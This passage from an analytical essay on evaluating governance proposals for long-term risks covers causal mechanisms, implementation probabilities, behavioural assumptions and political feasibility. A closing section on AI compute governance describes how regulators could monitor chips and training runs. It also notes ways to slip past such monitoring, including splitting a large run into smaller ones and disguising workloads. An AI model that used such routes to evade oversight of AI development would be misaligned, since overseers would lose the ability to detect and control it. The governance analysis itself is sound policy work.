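The figure leaves out five drivers: dependence on votes, dependence on firms with short horizons, round-the-clock news, concern for identifiable victims, and weak reactions to statistical risks. A package doesn't have to address every driver, but one it leaves out can stop its other measures from working. For example, if ministers depend on voters who want lower taxes this year, they may decide to put up with looking unprepared in front of Caney's committee, however much they dislike it.

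A line linking a driver to a remedy doesn't explain how the remedy would work. Caney's text explains more than his figure does, most fully for procrastination. He cites the psychologists Frank Wieber and Peter Gollwitzer, who recommend that procrastinators make specific plans for when, where and how they will start. His committee would ask ministers exactly what they are doing about a long-term goal. A minister who expects the question has a reason to make a plan, and having a plan makes action more likely. This last step is doubtful because the people in the psychological research carry out their own plans, while a minister's plan depends on a budget and on people who didn't form the intention, including the department's staff and quite possibly the next minister.

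### Support factors

A remedy that worked in one place can also fail in another because the new place lacks something the remedy needs. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie call such a condition a support factor in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They compare a policy to one ingredient of a cake, which can't make the cake without the others.

A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave extra food to young children who were not growing properly and taught their mothers about feeding. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counts it among the very few programmes in the world that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. Bangladesh adopted a similar design for its Integrated Nutrition Program, which ran from 1996 to 2002. According to the nutrition charity ENN, the Bangladeshi programme worked through non-governmental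 organisations in local communities. Evaluators found little or no effect on malnutrition there.

Cartwright and Hardie discuss two reasons for the difference. Some Bangladeshi families used the programme's food to replace the child's usual share, which somebody else then ate. The programme also gave its lessons to mothers, who largely decided what their children ate in Tamil Nadu. But in rural Bangladesh men usually did the shopping, and in households with several generations the mother-in-law often divided up the food, so a mother might have no way of using what she learned.

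Let the outcome be y = a + bx + w, where x is the amount of the measure, b is the effect of one unit of it, a is a constant, and w is everything else that affects the outcome. The support factors determine b. The results from Tamil Nadu showed that b was positive there, but even a perfect trial in Tamil Nadu could not have shown what b was in Bangladesh.

The example also shows how general the steps in a chain should be. "Teach the mother" was true to the original programme but did not suit Bangladesh. "Teach whoever controls the child's food" would have suited both places, and would have led the Bangladeshi programme to teach fathers and grandmothers as well. An assessor who wants to copy Finland's Committee for the Future could describe its role just as generally, perhaps as a group of legislators whom the government has to take seriously. A special committee can fill that role in some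 parliaments, but only the budget committee can in others.

Nobody can be sure that a list of support factors is complete. Heaver attributes the success in Tamil Nadu to strong commitment and good strategy at the top, good detailed design in the field, and intensive analysis before the programme began. This overlaps very little with the explanation based on shopping and mothers-in-law, and both may be right. Observers give these different lists even for a programme that thousands of people ran for years, so the list for an untried institution will certainly have gaps. The best an assessor can do is go through the chain and ask who has to act at each step and what they would need in order to act.

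### A requirement for AI rules

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes making mechanisms a formal part of regulation. The framework has a component for "mechanism specification". For each type of harm, such as discrimination or a safety failure, the regulator would have to provide:

- **Causal pathways:** how the harm arises.
- **Intervention points:** where in the causal chain a rule can act.
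- **Effect heterogeneity:** where, and for whom, the rule would work better or worse.
- **Evidence requirements:** what evidence would distinguish between rival accounts of the cause.

Discrimination in hiring shows why the pathways matter. If the cause is biased training data, Paz argues, a rule about the model alone won't be enough. If the cause is an employer's old habits, which the software merely automates, cleaning the data won't help. And if the results reflect inequality across the labour market, there may be no technical rule that can fix them.

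The framework comes from Paz's research on why engineering students at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina drop out. First-semester marks predicted dropout well, but they mostly reflected how well prepared students were when they arrived, which the university could not change. The university also took away full enrolment rights from students who completed too few courses. Losing those rights made students more likely to leave, beyond what their poor performance would explain. The university could change this rule, but an assessor looking only for the best predictor of dropout would have chosen the marks instead.

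The same distinction would be useful in AI policy, but the framework is still only a suggestion that nobody has implemented. Paz acknowledges that the evidence comes from one university, that AI systems do not generate such dense data, and that there is a risk of bias because Paz developed both the student research and the argument for transferring it. A regulator who filled in the four items today would often have to guess.

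Even so, the requirement about evidence improves on Boston's procedure, which asks authors to state their assumptions but not to say what would count against them. Suppose a regulator wants to test each component of an AI system separately, and a critic objects that harm arises from how the components work together. Readers can ask the critic for an example in which every component passed and the whole system still did damage. If such cases are common, the regulator is intervening in the wrong place. An author who cannot name any such observation has given readers an explanation they cannot check.

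### The arithmetic of a chain

Once someone has written out the steps, they can estimate the probability of each. If the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not affect the chances of another, the probability that the whole plan succeeds is the product of the steps' probabilities. A plan with five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding (0.8⁵), so it is likely to fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

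Adding a second independent route to the same outcome can help more than making one step of a single route certain. A route with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has about a 33 per cent chance overall. With two such routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67², or about 55 per cent. Making one step certain in a single route would raise its chance only to 41 per cent. To reach 55 per cent with one route, every step would have to improve from 80 to about 89 per cent.

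The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Implementation* (1973). They studied a federal programme meant to create jobs for unemployed people from minority groups in Oakland, California, through public works and business loans. Almost everyone involved supported it, and Congress provided the money, but several years later it had created few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements the programme had needed. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 was 0.99⁷⁰, or about even. At 95 per cent each, it falls below 3 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is about one in six million.

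Some federal programmes do work, though this argument implies that almost none should. In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that probability theory can explain their success under more realistic assumptions. One such assumption is that officials who are refused can usually ask again. If each attempt at an agreement has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, and officials can try up to three times, each agreement has a chance of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The chance of securing all 70 then rises from one in six million to about 57 per cent.

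Bowen also considered bundling decisions. If officials combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance of approval, they have about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten approved. Early agreements may also make later ones easier through a bandwagon effect, and officials can scale back the policy so that it needs fewer agreements.

These replies also rest on assumptions. A minister who refused because the budget was tight may agree next year, but one who refused on principle will probably refuse again. A package is as easy to approve as a single item only if no party strongly objects to anything in it. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out, and that success may require organisations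 to depend on one another.

Five steps with an 80 per cent chance each give a 33 per cent chance of overall success only if the steps are independent, and in a governance proposal they rarely are. A government that dislikes an advisory body can cut its budget, ignore its reports and leave policy alone, so the steps tend to fail together. They also tend to succeed together under a friendly government. If all five steps succeeded under a sympathetic government and failed under any other, the chain would have an 80 per cent chance. Success at one step can also make another less likely. A report blunt enough to attract attention, for example, may provoke the government into cutting the budget. If every attempt failed at exactly one step, each step could still succeed 80 per cent of the time, but the chain would never succeed. The same five figures are therefore compatible with any answer from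 0 to 80 per cent.

Dependence has the reverse effect on alternative routes. A second route is valuable because it may work when the first does not. If both routes need the same minister's support, they may fail on the same occasions, in which case two routes with a 33 per cent chance each are no more likely to succeed than one. Caney's package has this weakness, because a poor council would damage both the manifesto and the committee's scrutiny of it.

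An assessor can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by estimating how likely each one is to succeed if the earlier ones have. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). For the advisory body, this means asking how likely its reports are to attract attention if it already has enough money and has done good work. That probability may be much higher than it would be for advisory bodies in general.

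The result still depends on how finely someone divides the chain. A critic who lists ten steps and gives each 80 per cent arrives at 11 per cent, whereas a vague author who mentions only two arrives at 64, so the more careful description looks like the worse plan. In principle, smaller steps should have higher probabilities, which would avoid this problem, but people who choose the figures by feel may not adjust them enough. The arithmetic is more useful for finding the step that most affects the answer than for forecasting whether a proposal will succeed.

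### When a plausible mechanism does harm

The criterion faces a harder test in medicine, where researchers can run a trial to find out whether a convincing mechanism was right. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to prevent deaths, and prescribed them.

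The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and identified those whose extra beats went away. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or take a placebo. The first step of the mechanism had therefore already worked in everyone they compared.

Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on them died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in 1989 and continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the project, reports that they ended that trial early too, because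 more patients on the drug died of heart problems in the first two weeks and there was little prospect of a long-term benefit.

The weak point was the assumption that extra beats cause death. The evidence was that the two occurred together, but extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death. Treating the best predictor of dropout as the best place to intervene is the same mistake. The drugs must also have harmed patients in another way, since suppressing a harmless symptom would not have killed anyone. Nobody knew how they did so when the final results came out.

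In the simplest models, the total effect of a measure is the sum of its effects along every path to the outcome, and the effect along each path is the product of the effects at each step. The heart drugs were meant to reduce deaths by reducing extra heartbeats, but that path contributed little or nothing, and at least one other path increased deaths. Doctors who knew only the intended path could tell that it should reduce deaths, but not that a larger harmful effect would outweigh it.

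An advisory council's reports inform ministers, but they may also give ministers an excuse to wait for the next report. If the second effect is larger, the council makes delay worse. Even then, its early results could look good, with more reports, more debates and more ministers quoting the evidence. Doctors who gave the heart drugs outside a trial were in a similar position. They saw the extra beats disappear, and more than nine in ten of the trial's patients on the drugs were alive at the end of the follow-up. Only the comparison with the placebo group revealed the harm, and most proposals for governing long-term risks will never have such a group.

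A complete chain of steps from the remedy to the intended outcome, with some evidence for every step, shows that the remedy could work, which is more than many proposals show. It also indicates the direction of the effect along that path and where the path is most likely to break. It does not indicate the size of the effect, because the chain for an advisory body is the same whether its reports change one decision in three or one in two hundred. It also cannot rule out side effects, because it contains only the steps that lead to the intended outcome.

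An assessor can at least look for the other paths by asking how the remedy might make the problem worse. Later governments cannot touch the locked school fund, for example, but they can cut the ordinary school budget by the same amount. The schools would then be no better off, much as the Bangladeshi child received the programme's food while someone else ate the child's usual share.

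## Are the assumptions about behaviour realistic?

Almost every step in a mechanism depends on somebody acting in a particular way, so anyone who proposes a remedy is also predicting how people will behave, whether or not they write the predictions down. The locked fund's designers, for example, failed to expect that a government would cut the ordinary school budget once the fund started to pay out. The cut breaks no rule, and it is the response that suits the government best.

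### What each kind of measure assumes

Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, sorted these predictions by the kind of measure that relies on them. They assume that public policy nearly always tries to get people to do things they might not otherwise do, or enables them to. People may fail to act because they think the law does not tell or allow them to, they have no reason to, they lack the means, they disagree with the values involved, or nobody knows what would help. Schneider and Ingram match each obstacle to a kind of tool. The last column of the table applies their scheme to long-term risks.

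| Tool | What its user assumes about people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They generally do as the law says, even without reward or penalty | A constitutional duty towards future generations |
| Incentives | They pursue their own benefit and respond to money, liberty or other tangible payoffs | Politicians' pensions that depend on later results |
| Capacity | They are willing to act but lack information, skills or resources | An independent council that reports on trends |
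| Symbols and exhortation | They act on their beliefs and values, and labels and images influence them | An annual day for debating the distant future |
| Learning | They do not yet know what works but can find out by trying | Regional trials with a duty to evaluate them |

Each assumption is true of some people some of the time. Schneider and Ingram note that a surprising number of motorists stop at a red light late at night with no other car in sight, so authority can work without a visible penalty. Ignorance can also be the obstacle. In surveys of juvenile courts that had not adopted mediation between offenders and victims, most simply had not thought about it, and a leaflet might be enough for such courts.

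Schneider and Ingram also suggest that the choice of policy tool may depend on whom it targets. For example, some policy-makers may believe that business leaders respond to financial rewards and poor people to punishment. If a proposal assumes that two groups think or behave differently, an assessor should ask for evidence. Proposals to protect future people often make this kind of assumption when they contrast short-sighted voters with far-sighted guardians.

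### The symmetry test

An author who blames a problem on a general human weakness should either assume that the people meant to solve it share that weakness or explain why they don't. Caney uses this symmetry test against several rivals to his own package.

One of them is a plan by the philosopher Thomas Wells, who wrote in 2014 that "current citizens can't help but be short-sighted". Wells wanted to give votes to civic organisations such as charitable foundations, environmental groups and non-partisan think tanks. Caney describes these as votes in a legislature, but the passage he quotes is about a block of votes worth perhaps 10 per cent of the electorate, shared equally among the organisations. ConservativeHome's *Heresy of the week* (2014) quotes more of the essay, in which Wells says the organisations would need a credible motive to defend the basic interests of future generations as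 a whole, and the expertise to calculate the long-term effects of policy. He conceded that they would have to be "more than human".

Caney asks why anyone should think these organisations less short-sighted than ordinary citizens, and finds no explanation. Wells's requirements describe a suitable guardian, but they don't show that a charity would be one. A supporter could reply that a foundation with a large endowment never has to win an election and may expect to exist in a hundred years. But the people who run it have careers of ordinary length, and an environmental group that lives on annual donations has to show its donors results every year. The assumption might therefore be realistic for a few rich foundations but not for most campaigning groups, which makes it more important to know who would choose the organisations. Caney points out that Wells leaves this open too.

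He makes the same objection to letting parents vote on behalf of their children, since parents may be no more far-sighted than anyone else. Defenders have a better answer here. University of Manchester's *Votes for kids* argues that the interests of parents and children largely overlap on the policies that matter most, such as childcare and schooling. For instance, young people with poor prospects stay financially dependent on their parents for longer. This argument doesn't require parents to be unusually far-sighted, but it covers only the children's lifetimes. Some commenters on *Institutions for Future Generations* expected people to cast a second vote exactly as they cast their first. John replied with a Japanese survey in which some parents voted differently for their child than for themselves, an effect he called non-trivial but not drastic.

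Caney also rejects the idea that independent central banks take a long view while politicians and voters do not. He relies on Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), which combines formal theory with statistics from dozens of central banks in developed and developing countries. Adolph found that professional backgrounds shape central bankers and career concerns drive them. He writes that the sector in which someone worked before joining a central bank strongly predicts their career after leaving it, which creates an opportunity to exchange policy for a future job.

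This is good evidence that central bankers are not neutral, but weaker evidence that they are short-sighted. Someone who hopes for a job at a private bank may keep inflation low to please future employers, and low inflation may well be the right policy for the long term. The most useful lesson for an assessor is to ask where the members of any independent body come from and where they hope to work next.

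Caney says that his package makes no asymmetric assumptions. He assumes only that politicians will think about the long term if they have to justify their policies' effects on it and a committee checks. That is a reasonable answer for the committee, because its members are ordinary politicians with a different task. John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, cites evidence that people in institutions tend to take on the roles they are given. The answer is less convincing for the council that would supply the committee with reports. Professional associations in the sciences and humanities would choose its members. Scholars also have career interests, and an association might well send people who will defend its discipline's funding. Caney could reply that the council only publishes reports, which other experts can check. But if the council is safe because it has little power,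 it also can't do much for the long term.

### Do the young look further ahead?

Proposals to give the young more political power include lowering the voting age, giving young people's votes extra weight and reserving seats for them in parliament. Supporters can at least offer a reason for favouring the young, which is that a 20-year-old, unlike an 80-year-old, can expect to be alive in fifty years. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, presents arguments for voting at 16 and for youth quotas.

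John looked for evidence that the young are more far-sighted. Economists measure impatience by a person's discount rate, which is how quickly a benefit loses value to that person as the wait for it grows. Of the studies he cites, five found that older people discount the future more, six found that they discount it less, and three found no relationship. Many covered delays of less than a year, over which a short life expectancy hardly matters. Only three looked at least ten years ahead. John sees no clear message in those three, although he lists them all among the studies in which older people discounted more. A further difficulty is that people often vote differently from how they spend. He mentions citizens who vote to ban products they regularly buy.

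Votes are more direct evidence. Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2018), in *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, analysed nearly 178,000 survey responses about 305 Swiss referenda held between 1981 and 2017. They estimated that an 80-year-old was about ten percentage points less likely than a 20-year-old to support the environmental side, after allowing for other differences between voters. John reports this gap as 10 per cent, but the relative difference is 18 per cent. The gap was more than fifteen points on issues such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age. John sets such results aside because a worker who votes for better unemployment benefits is protecting himself now, which doesn't require a long horizon.

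The ten-point gap is between the youngest and oldest voters, and no reform would replace all the old voters with young ones. If the gap were spread evenly over the sixty years between them, lowering the average voter's age by ten years would add less than two percentage points to the environmental vote. That would matter only in a close contest, but close contests do happen. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that at least five of the 97 referenda held since 2004 would have gone the other way if the electorate had kept its 1981 age structure. They expect an ageing population to make it harder to pass reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. In the version published in 2022, they still find an effect of ageing itself after separating it from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. So the effect is probably real, but it is small given that the reform would give citizens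 unequal votes.

John also cites a survey by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who asked 1,213 Americans about a hypothetical pension reform that would impose costs first to avoid larger ones later. Age made no discernible difference to their answers, which depended on whether they believed that the reform would work and that future leaders would keep to it. If that is generally true, a more reliable commitment would help future people more than a younger electorate would. Even far-sighted young voters may not look beyond their own lifetimes. One commenter on *Institutions for Future Generations* objected that age-based reforms would help only with the next fifty to a hundred years.

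John's alternative uses young people's life expectancy without relying on their outlook. Randomly selected citizens, all under 40, would sit in an assembly that advises the government. Thirty years later, the assembly of that time would set their pension bonus according to how well their decisions had served future people. The assembly thirty years after that would set its bonus in the same way. Each assembly would therefore have a reason to care what the assembly sixty years later will want, because that assembly will judge its judges, and so on. This plan passes the symmetry test because the bonus explains why the members would look ahead. But if each assembly paid the previous one the full bonus as a courtesy and expected the same from the next, members would receive it even for bad advice.

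### Looking for strategic responses

An assessor can search for such problems systematically by asking how each person whom a measure would reward or penalise could most easily get the reward, or avoid the penalty, without doing what the measure is meant to encourage.

One proposal in the comments on *Institutions for Future Generations* is a good case to practise on. Every citizen would receive shares in a new security that pays out in a hundred years. The amount would depend on a survey asking people then how much they approve of what was done during the century, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10. Holders could sell their shares before then, and buyers would pay more if they expected a good score, so decisions that help future people should make today's holders richer. The long wait need not deter buyers, as investors have bought hundred-year Austrian government bonds.

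Another commenter asked what would stop a holder from selling just before doing something harmful. If buyers know about the plan, the price falls before the holder can sell. But a holder who keeps the plan secret can sell in time to avoid the loss, and anyone able to bet on a falling price could make money from the damage.

Many people wouldn't even need to sell. In a country with 50 million citizens who own one share each, a factory owner might be able to earn £1 million by causing damage that takes £100 million off the total value of the shares. The owner's share would lose £2. The security might still affect how people vote on whether to allow the damage, because every voter would lose £2 and only one would gain £1 million. But it would do very little to change what people do privately.

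The people who answer the survey are a bigger problem. A third commenter pointed out that every security needs somebody who owes the money. If the money comes from taxes, taxpayers without shares have a reason to answer 0 and holders have a reason to answer 10, whatever they think of the past century. The commenter guessed that the price would soon fall to zero. Putting the money aside in advance wouldn't solve this, because whoever gets what is left over will want a low score. Asking only people with no stake in the result might help, if such people existed.

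The proposal also assumes that people can judge the past century fairly. Unlike the rest of the proposal, this assumption can be tested now. Supporters could ask people in several countries about the last hundred years and compare their answers with historians' assessments.

The same search exposes a weakness in Wells's plan. If some charities had votes, a political party would have a strong reason to set one up. The party wouldn't have to lie about the charity's purpose, because almost any cause can be presented as serving future generations. A commenter on *Institutions for Future Generations* gave two examples: halting all resource use to preserve the earth for them, and maximising resource use so that they inherit a larger economy. The commenter therefore preferred advisory bodies to powerful ones, which seemed more likely to be captured.

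### Should institutions be designed for knaves?

If people will exploit every weakness, it seems safest to design for the worst of them. In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be "a knave" with no aim but private interest. Hume didn't think that everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that this maxim could be false in fact but true in politics. He explained that people care about their honour in private life, but in politics they can count on their own party's approval whatever they do.

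The maxim is attractive for institutions that have to last. Over fifty years a knave will probably take charge at some point, and an institution that relies on good character will then fail. Safeguards against knaves also seem to place very little burden on honest people, though this assumes that honest people behave just as well once the safeguards are in place.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. Parents sometimes collected their children late from day-care centres, and a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers recorded lateness at ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for four weeks. Six of the centres then fined parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, while the other four served as controls. The fine lasted twelve weeks, according to an early draft of the paper (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). According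 to Econlife's *Unintended consequences from fines* (2018), the number of latecomers more than doubled. It did not fall when the centres abolished the fine.

The usual explanation is that the fine displaced a better motive. As Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe this explanation in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, the fine worked like a price and turned the extra care into a commodity. Schneider and Ingram distinguish a sanction, which expresses disapproval and aims to stop the behaviour, from a charge, which only limits how much of it there is. The centres intended the fine as a sanction, but the parents seem to have treated it as a charge.

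Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents could not know how a centre would react if they were often late, and some may have feared losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment. If this is what happened, an entirely selfish parent would have reacted in the same way, and the experiment is not evidence about good motives. It also tested only one small fine, and a large one might have worked.

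The design of a penalty matters. A French city later fined parents who were late to its day-care centres, and lateness fell during the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

The French scheme resembles what the political theorist Robert Goodin recommended in *The Theory of Institutional Design* (1996). Goodin argued that institutions should suit people with mixed motives, because designing only for knaves can make knaves of people who would otherwise behave well. The city first appealed to parents' consideration for the staff, and kept a serious penalty for those who didn't care. Goodin's advice is sensible but hard to apply to an untried institution, because the mixture of motives isn't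 known in advance. John thinks a clear mandate might be enough to make the members of his assembly consider future generations, and adds the bonus partly to guard against capture by industry. Nobody knows whether the bonus would strengthen or weaken their sense of duty, and John asks for experiments on it.

### Borrowed findings

When nobody has observed how people behave in a new institution, its supporters often borrow evidence from psychology. Caney calls his package "well-grounded in recent research in psychology and behavioural economics". His main example is the finding that people change their behaviour when somebody asks what they intend to do. By this reasoning, ministers who have to say what they are doing for the future should start doing more for it. He takes the finding from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) and calls it both "priming" and the "mere-measurement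 effect".

Psychologists mostly use "priming" for something else, the influence of cues that people barely notice, and that research has a poor replication record. In a famous 1996 study, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked away more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, timed the walking automatically, and found no such effect. Several other well-known priming results have also failed to replicate.

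Asking people about their intentions has done better, but not as well as readers of *Nudge* would expect. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that asking people the day before an election whether they intend to vote can make them as much as 25 per cent more likely to do so. In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich tested this with a larger sample and found no increase. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of many kinds of behaviour and found a small average effect.

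Caney's argument about procrastination relies on a better-supported finding, the benefit of making specific plans. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers compared two techniques in telephone calls to Pennsylvania voters before a 2008 primary election. Asking people whether they would vote had no significant effect on turnout. Helping them make a plan raised turnout by about four percentage points among those who answered the call, but the increase occurred only among people who were the sole voter in their household, probably because larger households had already made plans together. Ministers have officials who make plans for them, so they may be more like the larger households.

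An assessor can check how much an argument depends on a borrowed finding by removing the finding and seeing what still holds. Most of Caney's argument still holds, since ministers who expect hostile questions will prepare for them without any special psychological effect. But the experiments on voters did not test whether being questioned makes a government change its policy.

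## Can institutions adopt, enforce and keep the proposal?

Even if questioning by Caney's committee would make ministers plan further ahead, a parliament must first create the committee, ministers must attend when summoned, and the next parliament must keep it. An assessor should judge these three assumptions separately, because a measure that is easy to adopt may be impossible to enforce, and one that works well may not last beyond the government that introduced it.

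### The chance of adoption

Caney's criterion of political accessibility concerns how a proposal could come to be adopted. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith describe a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. They propose a categorical test and a comparative one, and apply both to basic principles, the institutions that would implement them, and the reforms that would lead to those institutions. An international agency with the right to inspect every data centre might be feasible as an institution, since a similar agency exists for nuclear material, but infeasible as a reform, because no major power would take the first step.

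Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives two definitions in terms of probability:

- **Binary:** an outcome O is feasible if some person or organised group has an action A for which P(O given A) is greater than zero.
- **Scalar:** the feasibility of O is P(O given A*), where A* is the available action most likely to bring O about.

Only hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, can make success impossible. Hardly any governance proposal violates one, so testing only whether a proposal is possible rules out very few. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make success less likely. People who call a reform unrealistic usually have soft constraints in mind.

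The scalar definition assumes that somebody makes a serious attempt. Lawford-Smith doesn't count that person's reluctance as a constraint, because people could otherwise escape an obligation by not wanting to fulfil it. It is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, whether or not he wants to. Other people's reluctance does count, so anyone else who tried to bring this about would have to overcome his refusal.

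For the same reason, no single figure describes the feasibility of Caney's committee. Suppose a prime minister with a safe majority would have a 95 per cent chance of success if they tried to set it up, but only a 2 per cent chance of trying. A supporter could call the committee 95 per cent feasible for the prime minister, a critic could put the chance of adoption by this route at just under 2 per cent (0.95 × 0.02), and both would be right. A donor considering whether to pay for a campaign needs to know the chance of adoption and have an estimate of how much the campaign would raise it.

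Writers disagree about whether poor prospects of adoption make a proposal less credible. They do if adoption is part of what the proposal promises. The rules of the New Shape Prize, which required models that major states would accept, reflected this view. Others think poor prospects affect only whether the proposal deserves anyone's effort now. Caney writes that there may be nothing wrong with a policy that nobody can reach, but that it would be wrong to spend time on such a "forlorn project". Lawford-Smith rules out only outcomes with no chance at all, and argues that one with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

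Much of this disagreement disappears once the author states the claim precisely. If none of the major powers wants to join a treaty, the claim that it will protect us by 2040 isn't credible, but the claim that it would halve the risk if they joined still can be. The reason for a refusal sometimes affects both claims, though. A government that rejects a treaty because it wants the banned weapons will probably cheat even if pressured into signing. But an assessor learns nothing about how well a committee would work if a legislature rejects it for lack of time.

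### How fast the prospects can change

Dror's *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (1969) defined political feasibility partly as a range of "time-sensitive" policy alternatives. Recent AI policy in the United States shows how quickly that range can change.

An October 2023 executive order required AI developers to report large training runs, and another order revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), was meant to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. That week, an assessor would have had good reason to predict that the leading AI companies would not promise the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

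On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

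The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

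This is a large change in six months, but smaller than the word "auditor" suggests. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the boards "will aim" to have a committee meet, which also stops short of a firm commitment. A June prediction that Washington would not impose audits by law was still correct in early December.

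A judgement about adoption should therefore be dated, specify which version of the measure it concerns, and name the events that would change the judgement. A run of accidents, for example, could lead to adoption, as the smell of the Thames led Parliament to approve London's sewers.

### Who would catch a violation?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and missing a deadline breaks no law. Anyone assessing a stricter rule would want to know who would detect violations, with what tools and how many staff, and what they could do about them.

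A proposal can be unenforceable simply because the agency has too few inspectors. If an agency has enough staff for 200 random inspections a year among 1,000 data centres, a given centre has about a 5 per cent chance of being inspected in any three months. A developer who could finish a forbidden training run and erase the records in that time would nearly always go undetected.

Better tools could make up for a shortage of inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the tools that governments might use to control AI through the chips it runs on. Chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect the buildings and power that large training runs need, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count calculations. Ansari identified 20 mechanisms and rated each for readiness, using the more cautious rating where published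 sources disagreed. The table shows most of these mechanisms.

| Task | Usable now | Usable soon | Needs research, or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' billing records; electricity use; trade data; software that recognises AI training when customers cooperate | Identity checks on cloud customers; a register of chips; software that checks a chip's location | Tamper-resistant meters on the chip that count its calculations |
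| Verification | Physical inspection | Remote checks that use the security features of commercial chips | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; a sealed extra processor that supervises the chip; training runs that need several governments' keys |
| Enforcement | Refusal of cloud service; export controls; licences that rely on developers' own reports | Limits on the size of chip clusters; comprehensive controls on chip production | Off-switches in the chip; remote disabling; licences that the hardware enforces |

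Ansari concludes that the tools for domestic regulation mostly exist or soon will, but the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, nobody has built a working prototype of an on-chip meter that could resist tampering by a determined owner. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software with the right access can reach them.

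Of the six tools Ansari puts at the core of a treaty, physical inspection and some controls on chipmaking equipment are usable now. States could start with these, but an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they have computed.

Even the usable tools work best when the people being monitored cooperate. The software that recognises AI training has been 95 per cent accurate on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A developer can also avoid detection by splitting a large job into smaller ones. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations to train, and Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which this could in theory be hidden as 58 separate runs of 10²². Electricity meters can reveal a large computing centre, but their readings alone can't show whether it is training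 AI or running a climate simulation.

Waiting for better tools is risky too. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. But governments can require these mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects this leverage to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If development is slow and the pessimistic assumptions hold, the mechanisms would arrive about two years too late. These estimates rest on one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along.

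However, an assessor shouldn't demand perfect tools. Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and, if a state cheats, leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find. A state with specialised laboratories could probably break into a few chips, but breaking into thousands would cost more than it was worth.

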